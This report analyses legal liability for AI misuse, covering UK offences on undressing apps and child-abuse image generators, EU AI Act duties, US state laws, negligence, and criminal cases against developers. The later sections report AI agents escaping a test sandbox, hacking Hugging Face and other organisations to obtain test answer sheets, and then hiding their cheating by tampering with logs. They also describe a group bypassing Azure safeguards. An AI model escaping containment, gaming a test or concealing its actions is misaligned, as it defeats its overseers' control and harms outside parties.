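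Jurisdiction is a weakness of section 99, which applies abroad to British citizens and bodies formed in the United Kingdom. Many undressing apps belong to neither. When Baroness Bertin raised this in the Lords, Levitt accepted that criminal offences generally apply only where prosecutors can establish British jurisdiction, and said that regulation can reach further. A foreign company that serves customers in Manchester might be said to supply its tool there, but prosecutors would still have to bring a defendant to court.

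### Section 72 and tools for making child abuse images

Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it is a crime to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or to possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for that use. The Act's term for such a thing is "CSA image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years. The Act has separate sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

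The offence did not come into force at the same time as section 99. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, explains that only certain provisions began on 29 June, although Kingsley Napley had written in May that the Act would take effect that day. The official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), Part 5, still listed section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, on 25 August 2026.

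The offence links a tool to the crime by how somebody made or altered it, not by what a reasonable person would think. It has no defence of reasonable steps. People accused of possessing or supplying a generator can instead prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. People accused of making or adapting one cannot use that defence, since they would almost certainly have known what they were building.

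The government aimed the offence at people who retrain an ordinary AI model on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. Creating abuse images was already illegal, but owning or selling the retrained model was not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) gives the government's reasons. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove abuse imagery, had discovered a webpage linking to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The charity also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet gives the increase as 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before.

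The government also said in the factsheet that the measure would not punish developers when offenders misuse their models: "This offence will not criminalise AI developers." A court would apply the section itself, which does not contain that sentence. But the section's words "made or adapted for use" support the same conclusion, because a company that trains a general image model does not make it for that purpose.

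### Five cases

The table applies both sections to five suppliers in England, assuming that section 72 is in force. The wording has not been tested in court, so the verdicts are predictions.

| Supplier | Section 99 (adults) | Section 72 (children) |
|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photographs | Guilty, unless it has a serious check for consent | Guilty if somebody made or adapted it for images of children |
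| General image model with tested filters | Very probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| The same model without filters | Depends on the circumstances, with almost no defence | Probably not guilty |
| Model altered to make sexual images of real people, then posted online | Guilty | Guilty if the alteration was for images of children |
| Website hosting the altered model | Protected if it did not know and removes the model promptly | Protected on the same terms |

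The undressing app is the easiest case under section 99, because its name and advertisements make its purpose clear. Asking customers to tick a box saying "I have permission" would not amount to taking all reasonable steps, because anyone could tick it. Section 72 is harder to apply. Software that undresses whoever is in a photograph will usually work on pictures of children too, and a prosecutor could argue that its maker built it for pictures of anybody. The defence would answer that the government aimed the offence at models altered to produce abuse imagery. An advertisement showing schoolgirls would largely settle that dispute in the prosecution's favour.

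A general image model with filters should fall outside section 99 under the reasonable-person test, because nobody would think a product that refuses to make nude images of real people was meant for making them. If a jury thought otherwise, the developer could use its test records to prove the defence. Filters for child abuse images are harder to test, because creating such an image is a crime even when the aim is to see whether the model will do it. The government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to authorise developers and charities to carry out such tests.

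If a model has no filters, much depends on the company's behaviour. A model that can make intimate images is not necessarily supplied for that purpose, or all makers of photo-editing software would be at risk. A developer that had advertised its model for landscapes and logos might well be innocent on the day of release. But a company that hosts a model supplies it afresh each day. If the developer learned after a month that thousands of customers were making fake nudes of strangers, and responded by advertising a "no limits" mode, a reasonable person would have good reason to think that it was supplying a generator of intimate images, among other things. The lack of filters would then also defeat the defence.

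Someone who retrains an open-weight model on pictures of an actress and posts the result has both adapted and supplied a generator. No later precaution can help him, because he cannot control the copies. The original model's developer can also take reasonable steps only before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data, but a reasonable person would judge the developer by the model it released, not by how others later changed it. A developer that released an open-weight image model with no safeguards, knowing that people would use it mostly for deepfakes, would have a much weaker defence.

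The law also treats people who download the altered model differently depending on what it generates. Possessing a tool that generates child abuse images is an offence under section 72. Possessing one that generates intimate images of adults is not an offence under section 99, although using it to make an image of someone without their consent is an offence under section 66E. Bertin had proposed a possession offence for adult tools too, but Levitt resisted it because the same tool might be illegal to keep on a laptop and legal to access through a website, where there is nothing to possess.

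Both sections protect a website that stores a model uploaded by a user, provided the site did not know what the model was at the time of upload and promptly removes it or blocks access on finding out. This gives the host no reason to search for such models, but a victim's complaint can trigger the duty to act. The protection covers storage only. If the site also runs the model on its own servers, so that visitors type a request and receive a picture, it is supplying a service itself. If its staff write the description that recommends the model for faking celebrities, a prosecutor could charge them with offering it.

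### Section 99 as a duty on developers

Section 99 is written as a tool-supply offence like section 3A, but in practice it also resembles an upstream duty, because the surest way for a developer to stay within the law is to install safeguards, test them and keep the records. British companies already face a similar arrangement for fraud. Since September 2025 a large company has been guilty of an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, unless the company can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. That offence influences companies mostly before any prosecution, by giving lawyers a reason to write a compliance programme.

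The duty is limited. It does not require anyone to assess a model before release or report risks to an authority, and no inspector can ask to see the filters. A developer whose product has no connection with intimate images can ignore the section. The phrase "all reasonable steps" leaves open what is reasonable for a small company and whether a safeguard that rivals use becomes compulsory. A court would settle these questions only after somebody had been harmed, whereas a regulator could publish a standard in advance.

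Because of these limits, a developer that releases an unfiltered general model could in some circumstances be guilty over images of adults, but would probably be safe under section 72 over images of children. This is odd, because the offence involving children carries the longer sentence. Kidron told the Lords that the government had chosen this result by narrowing her broader proposal to cover only files made deliberately and exclusively for creating abuse images. The final wording does not include "exclusively", but she was right that it does not cover a company that is merely indifferent.

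To cover that company, she proposed a duty instead of a crime. Her amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create child abuse images. Providers already covered by the Online Safety Act would have had to report a risk to Ofcom within two working days and then agree steps to reduce it. The Lords rejected the amendment on 2 March 2026 by 145 votes to 121.

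That vote is some evidence of responsibility shifting in the political sense, since one of the minister's reasons was that the bill already contained other measures. But Lord Hanson relied mainly on a different developer duty, in an amendment the government had tabled that day to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. He said that Kidron's version would duplicate the regulator's work and create legal uncertainty. Kidron replied that officials had been unable to tell her that the government's amendment covered the same things as hers. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the enacted power lets ministers extend existing online safety duties to providers of AI services. Until ministers use it, the law firm says, Parliament has only laid the groundwork for doing so.

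### Charges under the new British offences

No charge under section 99 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The offence applies only to what suppliers have done since 29 June, although it covers older apps that are still on offer. The Home Office published its guidance for police forces on the new offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the law took effect. An investigation would normally involve seizing computers, tracing payments and often asking another country for help, so the absence of trials in the first five months is weak evidence of how the police will use the offence. Nobody can have broken section 72 yet, because no commencement order has brought it into force.

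The offence may also reduce misuse without prosecutions. Levitt told the Lords that, once it was in force, social media and search companies would be required to have systems for removing illegal offers of undressing tools. An app that disappears from search results and advertisements loses many of its British customers, even if its owner stays outside Britain. How much that reduces misuse depends, as with filters, on how many customers find another supplier.

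### Microsoft and the Storm-2139 group

A developer can also sue facilitators. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a scheme to sell access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, the group had collected customers' stolen login credentials, bypassed the service's safeguards and sold the altered access to others, with instructions for making prohibited material. Much of the material consisted of sexual images, including fake ones of celebrities. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users.

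The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then blamed one another in online chats, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States and was preparing referrals to criminal authorities.

The lawsuit relied on laws about computer intrusion, racketeering and trademarks, among others, and did not need a deepfake offence. Microsoft was the developer's business partner and the victim of the theft, so it had legal claims against the group for breaking into Azure that the women in the images did not have. Its interests coincided with theirs as long as the misuse came through stolen accounts. If a paying customer had made the same images because a filter was missing, Microsoft could have been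 a defendant. If the group did the same today, its British member could face a charge under section 99 for offering a service, in addition to any charge for hacking.

### The European Union's ban

European Union law deals with users and suppliers in separate measures. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, making and then publishing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the American Act, it does not require them to punish people who keep the images to themselves.

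The EU has chosen regulation for suppliers. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add undressing tools to the practices banned by the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The agreement covers AI systems that produce child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gives companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the Parliament, the ban applies to systems offered for the purpose of making such images and to systems offered without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The second part would include an unfiltered general model, which section 72 does not cover, without a test of what a reasonable person would think the model was for.

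A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to companies outside Europe that put their systems on the EU market, which avoids the jurisdiction problem that Levitt described. However, collecting a fine from an anonymous app studio with no European assets may be as hard as arresting its owner.

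## Duties placed on model developers

The EU's ban on undressing tools deals with one kind of abuse. The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most powerful general models, whatever people use them for, and California and New York have passed narrower laws about similar models. In Britain, by contrast, an online service's duties depend on the list of crimes its users can commit.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

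The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm's guide, explains that a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

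The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

The definition of systemic risk leaves out much ordinary crime. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples. Help with hacking clearly fits the definition. Romance fraud might count as harmful manipulation if it reached enough people, but small models can also write convincing love letters,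 and the Chinese dating-app studio used one for some of its messages. A developer could therefore argue that the risk of fraud is not specific to its advanced model and that this part of the Act does not require it to address that risk.

Most of the largest developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security promises to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, to measure each model against that limit, and to send the Commission a report when it releases the model. To measure the risk of misuse, testers try to get help with hacking or weapons from the model, as a determined criminal would. The code suggests safeguards such as filtering the training data, monitoring requests and releasing a model in stages. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents,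 such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the code. Meta has not signed. It has the same legal duties, but *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers outside the code to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

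These duties also apply to developers of open-weight models with systemic risk, but rarely to a criminal who retrains one. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining a model on malware uses a tiny fraction of that, so tool-supply offences are a better basis for prosecuting the criminal.

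The ban on undressing tools targets a particular misuse and has no size threshold. It is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and has applied since 2 December. A supplier whose system is not intended to make the banned images still breaks the law if those images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must be in line with the state of the art and account for predictable ways of getting round them.

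The same article bans businesses from using a system to make such images. A company that offers an unsafe system and a customer that abuses it can both break the law, and the customer's breach does not excuse the company's. Private individuals are mostly outside the ban on use, because the AI Act does not cover personal, non-professional use. Criminal law therefore has to deal with cases such as a teenager faking a picture of a classmate. The amending law expressly allows prosecutions alongside the ban, provided nobody is punished twice for the same conduct.

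While legislators were negotiating the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, warned that it could hurt open-source developers. The group argued that companies with proper safeguards should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly meets this concern. It does not count images that people can make only after significant technical modification, and the way a company released its system affects which corrections are considered reasonable.

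### The Commission's first inquiries

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that a negligent breach is enough, so the Commission need not show that the developer wanted anyone to misuse its model.

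Soares reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. That is a small staff for inspecting the world's largest technology companies. The Trump administration has also attacked EU fines on American firms, which may make the Commission more cautious.

In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, sending requests for information to developers it did not name. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", the topic most relevant to crime by users (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

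Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer in which AI agents from both companies escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

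Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those activities. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that calling an agent "put into service" because it escaped from a test would be a stretch.

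An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not police testing itself but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and was one of the victims, affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

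Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, which helps the Commission. But the duty applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, and a company can argue that it had not yet done so with the model that escaped. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the development exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase refers to planned trials with human participants, though, so it does not fit an accidental break-in well.

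The outcome may reveal little about misuse by users, because no customer was committing a crime in these cases. The Commission could win the argument about laboratories without showing how it would treat a developer whose customers were running a fraud.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to the California law.

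| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | More than 10^26 training operations, with most duties only for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Close to California's |
| Required act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report incidents within 72 hours |
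| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Requests for information, but no announced fine | No publicly known penalty | None, since the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

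A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The American laws also require less. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its own rules and follow them, but it doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. A company with vague rules therefore faces less legal risk than one with precise rules. Fiorinelli and Zucca call the general approach "mandatory self-regulation", in which the law obliges companies to adopt measures against misuse. The EU's code of practice also leaves much to the developer, but the Commission can reject the developer's assessment.

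Early complaints in California have been about whether a company kept its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework.

SB 53 covers misuse only when it poses a catastrophic risk, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in particular ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Even a very profitable romance scam would fall far short of the harm thresholds. A large ransomware attack might cause over $1 billion in damage and still not be covered if human hackers directed the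 model throughout. These two state laws therefore impose no duty for most of the misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their reports.

### How a user's crime creates a duty in Britain

The British system reaches much smaller harms because it starts from individual crimes. For example, it is a crime to share a fake nude picture of a colleague without her consent. If someone posts one on a social network, the post is illegal content under the Online Safety Act, which defines illegal content as anything that is an offence to publish, possess or view.

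The network must assess in advance how likely such content is to appear, and must take the picture down quickly once it knows about it. If the offence is on Parliament's list of "priority offences", the network must also take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering such content and to reduce the risk that people will use the service to commit the crime. Ofcom can investigate and fine a network that does too little.

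The duty applies when the network's moderators have reasonable grounds to infer that the elements of the offence are present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to think that a defence would succeed. No conviction is required, so a post can trigger the duty even if the police never identify its author.

Creating an offence for users can enlarge companies' duties, and Parliament did this deliberately in 2026. According to Osborne Clarke, the Crime and Policing Act adds two offences to the priority list: creating a fake intimate image and asking someone to create one. A public post that asks a chatbot to undress a stranger can itself be illegal content. The network also has to consider whether its design makes such requests easy.

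The Act requires networks to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report, and search engines to stop showing it. A company that disobeys an Ofcom decision enforcing that duty commits a crime. Ministers can also set up a register of known images, with penalties of up to £3 million for companies that ignore it.

Parliament had already made fraud a priority offence, along with making or supplying articles for use in fraud. This gave networks a reason to look for people who advertise scam kits as well as for scammers.

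### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

The system works only for services that the Online Safety Act covers. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (February 2026) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally does not cover images made without a web search. The exceptions are images that users can share with one another and pornographic images, for which the service must check users' ages.

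Three days after Ofcom published this explanation, creating a fake intimate image of an adult became a crime in England and Wales. But a company running a chatbot had no duty under the Act to stop a user from committing this crime in a private conversation if nobody shared the image. Ofcom could investigate the social network X over the spread of Grok's images, but it said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones.

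Ministers could close this gap with their new power, under the Crime and Policing Act, to extend online safety duties to AI services. Osborne Clarke describes AI services as internet services that can produce AI-generated content, even if they also do other things. The power covers the risk that people will use these services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Parliament's list of those offences would then determine what a chatbot company has to prevent, as it already does for social networks.

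When the Act became law, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope". A developer's duties will depend largely on whom the regulations treat as running a service. If a developer licenses its model to a separate company for use in an app, that company would probably be treated as running the service, and the developer might have a duty only through its contract with the company.

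### Negligence and product liability

Victims can also sue a developer for harm that its model helped to cause. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it acted less carefully than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Omitting a precaution is careless when *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

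Suppose a filter would cost a developer $2 million a year, and without it there is a one in ten chance each year that criminals will use the model to cause $50 million of harm. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If the filter would stop half of the attempts, it would save an expected $2.5 million a year, so leaving it out is careless. If it would stop only a fifth, it would save $1 million, and a reasonable company could do without it. Few developers or courts could estimate these quantities reliably, but a duty to assess misuse at least requires companies to try to estimate them.

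The criminal's own choice does not always defeat a negligence claim. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him on the freeway and forced another car off the road, killing the driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest had created the danger that listeners would drive recklessly. A victim could make the same argument against a company that marketed a realistic voice-cloning tool without checking whose voices customers were copying.

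Under product liability law in most American states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks, which can include misuse by customers. It is less clear whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, and treated its app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties later settled, so no appeal court ruled on the point.

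Negligence and product liability claims suit injured people better than defrauded ones, because American courts usually refuse to award damages for purely financial losses under either. A romance scam victim would need another basis for suing, such as a consumer protection law, and would still have to show that the developer's conduct caused the loss.

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product in the United States by classifying AI systems as products, so that people could sue when one causes harm. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) announced the bill in September 2025. Hawley, a Republican, proposed it with the Democrat Dick Durbin, and compared AI companies to the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child. As introduced, the bill would also hold a business that deploys an AI system liable,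 alongside the developer, if the business substantially changes the system or intentionally misuses it.

Senators were negotiating a different proposal in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.

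The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text by mid-September. Cruz described the aim as preventing biological and nuclear catastrophes, so the duty might not address fraud or deepfakes. Neither the draft nor the AI LEAD Act appears to have become law by early December 2026.

A 2024 EU directive already treats software, including AI, as a product, as the AI LEAD Act would in the United States. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts judge a product's safety partly by how people can be expected to use it. If a defect and another person's act together cause damage, the other person's role does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover purely financial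 losses, so fraud victims are in much the same position as in the United States.

### Duties and tool-supply offences compared

The table uses section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act and section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act as examples of tool-supply offences.

| | Regulatory duty | Civil claim | Tool-supply offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Starts before release and continues while the model is in use | After harm | As soon as someone makes, offers or supplies the tool |
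| Mental element | EU fines require at least negligence | Negligence, or none in some product claims | Intention or belief under section 3A, or a reasonable-person test under section 99 |
| Burden of proof | The regulator must prove a breach, but in the EU a developer outside the code must show that it complies | The victim must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true | The prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but under section 99 the accused must prove that it took all reasonable steps |
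| Need for a convicted user | No | No | No |
| Penalty | Fines, and in the EU orders to restrict or recall a model | Compensation | Up to two years in prison under section 3A and three under section 99, or a fine |
| Evidence available | Risk assessments, incident reports and, in the EU, access to the model | Documents that the court orders the company to disclose | Devices, messages, advertisements and payment records that the police can obtain |

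The largest practical difference is in how authorities obtain evidence. A police officer normally needs grounds to suspect a crime before searching a company's computers, but the Commission can ask a developer for a risk assessment without suspecting anyone. If the developer never did one, the omission is itself a breach, much like the failures that TD Bank and Binance admitted.

A duty to assess misuse also produces evidence for the other two routes. Suppose a developer's assessment records that one of its tools, sold separately for testing networks, will probably attract more criminals than testers. A prosecutor could use that document to prove the belief that section 3A(2) requires, and a victim could use it to show that the harm was foreseeable. Under section 99, records of careful testing would instead help the developer.

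A developer's lawyers might respond by making the assessments vague. The Commission can partly counter this by using its power to test a model itself. California's attorney general has no equivalent power under SB 53 and depends more on what companies publish and report, and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation. Experts advising the Commission warned in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

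## Criminal charges against developers themselves

Records of risk assessments can help convict a developer only if the developer has committed a crime. A prosecutor might argue that the developer has done so when a user commits a crime with the model's help, when the product itself is illegal, or when an AI agent does something criminal that no user asked for.

### A shooting in Florida

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He alleged that ChatGPT had advised the suspect on guns and ammunition, and on when and where on campus he would find the most people. Uthmeier said his prosecutors would have charged a person with murder for giving those answers. His office demanded OpenAI's policies and staff training materials on users who threaten to harm others.

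The legal theory is accomplice liability, based on a Florida statute that treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT was responsible. It said the chatbot had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company also said it had passed information about the suspect's account to the police.

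Uthmeier's comparison of ChatGPT with a person leaves out the hardest step, which is proving intent. To convict a helper, a Florida jury must find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen, and ChatGPT cannot be an accomplice because it is not a person. Prosecutors would need an employee who knew what the suspect was planning and wanted him to succeed, and it is unlikely that any employee had read the conversation.

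Employees sometimes read such conversations. In 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent content, and some staff wanted to warn the Canadian police, but the company decided the threat was not imminent enough. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The staff knew the customer was worrying but did not know of a planned attack on a particular day, and courts rarely treat a failure to call the police as helping to commit the crime.

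Manslaughter might suit Florida's prosecutors better because it does not require intent to kill. In 1999 they charged SabreTech, which had maintained ValuJet's aircraft, with manslaughter. Badly packed oxygen generators that the company had handled had caused a fire that brought down a ValuJet airliner and killed 110 people. SabreTech ended the state case two years later by pleading no contest to a single hazardous-waste charge. Unlike SabreTech, OpenAI could argue that the gunman's decision to shoot was a superseding cause.

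### Alien Chat

Shanghai prosecutors charged the two makers of Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app, without needing a user to have committed a crime. Customers used the app to talk to invented characters, often about sex. The makers, surnamed Liu and Chen, did not train the underlying model, so they were integrators rather than developers. They wrote the instructions that the model received before each conversation, which allowed it to describe sexual scenes without regard to moral or legal limits.

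The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and it collected more than 3.6 million yuan (about $500,000). Investigators sampled 12,495 conversations from 150 paying customers and classified 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. In September 2025 the Xuhui District court convicted both men of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced Liu to four years in prison and Chen to eighteen months.

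On appeal in January 2026, the defence argued that each conversation was private and that the instructions were meant to make the characters livelier, not to produce pornography. The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court adjourned the hearing without ruling. The appeal raises the question of who "produces" a text that a customer and a model write together. If whoever runs the service does, a general chatbot company could be guilty whenever a customer coaxes something obscene out of its model. The trial court had a narrower basis for convicting, because the two men had deliberately removed the model's restraints. A company that kept the restraints in place would be in a much stronger position if a determined customer got around them.

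Most democracies would not jail anyone for erotic chat between an adult and a machine, but they use the same type of offence for other products. Section 99 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act applies it to tools for making intimate images, and in the United States, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would apply it to chatbots. According to the excerpt on Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking website, the bill would make it a crime to design or offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard" that it poses a risk of soliciting minors for sexual conduct. Prosecutors would not have to identify a child whom the chatbot had harmed. Hawley's office says that the bill also covers chatbots that urge minors to hurt themselves or others, and that a Senate committee approved it unanimously.

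### Agents that broke out of tests

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, after deliberately relaxing the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's briefing, describes how the models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the open internet. Two days later the models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the platform that hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions there.

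The models were trying to get the answer sheets for the test. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents then spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

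The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It found that its models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. By the end of September OpenAI had also disclosed intrusions into American and Australian government systems.

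A law against using AI for hacking would not have covered any of this, because no customer was involved. Prosecutors could not treat the companies as accomplices either, since a model cannot be a principal offender. The companies also had not supplied a hacking tool to anyone. OpenAI was the developer and the user, because its own staff had set the agents their task. The staff wanted the agents to hack, but only the targets inside the test.

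### The intent requirement

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. Cohen and colleagues list the offences a prosecutor might consider.

| Offence under the CFAA | Mental element | Difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | Intending to access it without authorisation | No employee is known to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face |
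| Access as part of a fraud | Knowing that the access is unauthorised, and intending to defraud | The agents were cheating on OpenAI's own test, and no employee had asked them to |
| Sending damaging code | Knowing that one is sending it, and intending damage | Staff started the agents knowingly but wanted no damage outside the test |
| Reckless damage | Intending the unauthorised access, and being reckless about damage | Recklessness about the access itself is not enough |

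Cohen and colleagues think there is a plausible case under the last offence against a company that disables a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it a path to the internet. That may well be reckless, but under this clause recklessness is enough only for the damage. The prosecutor must also prove that somebody meant to get into the computer without permission.

The precedents they cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers. He had not meant to cause damage, and the court held that the crime did not require such intent, but he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. In a 2021 case, a court let a Porsche owner sue over a remote update that went wrong, but Porsche had sent the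 update to the car on purpose.

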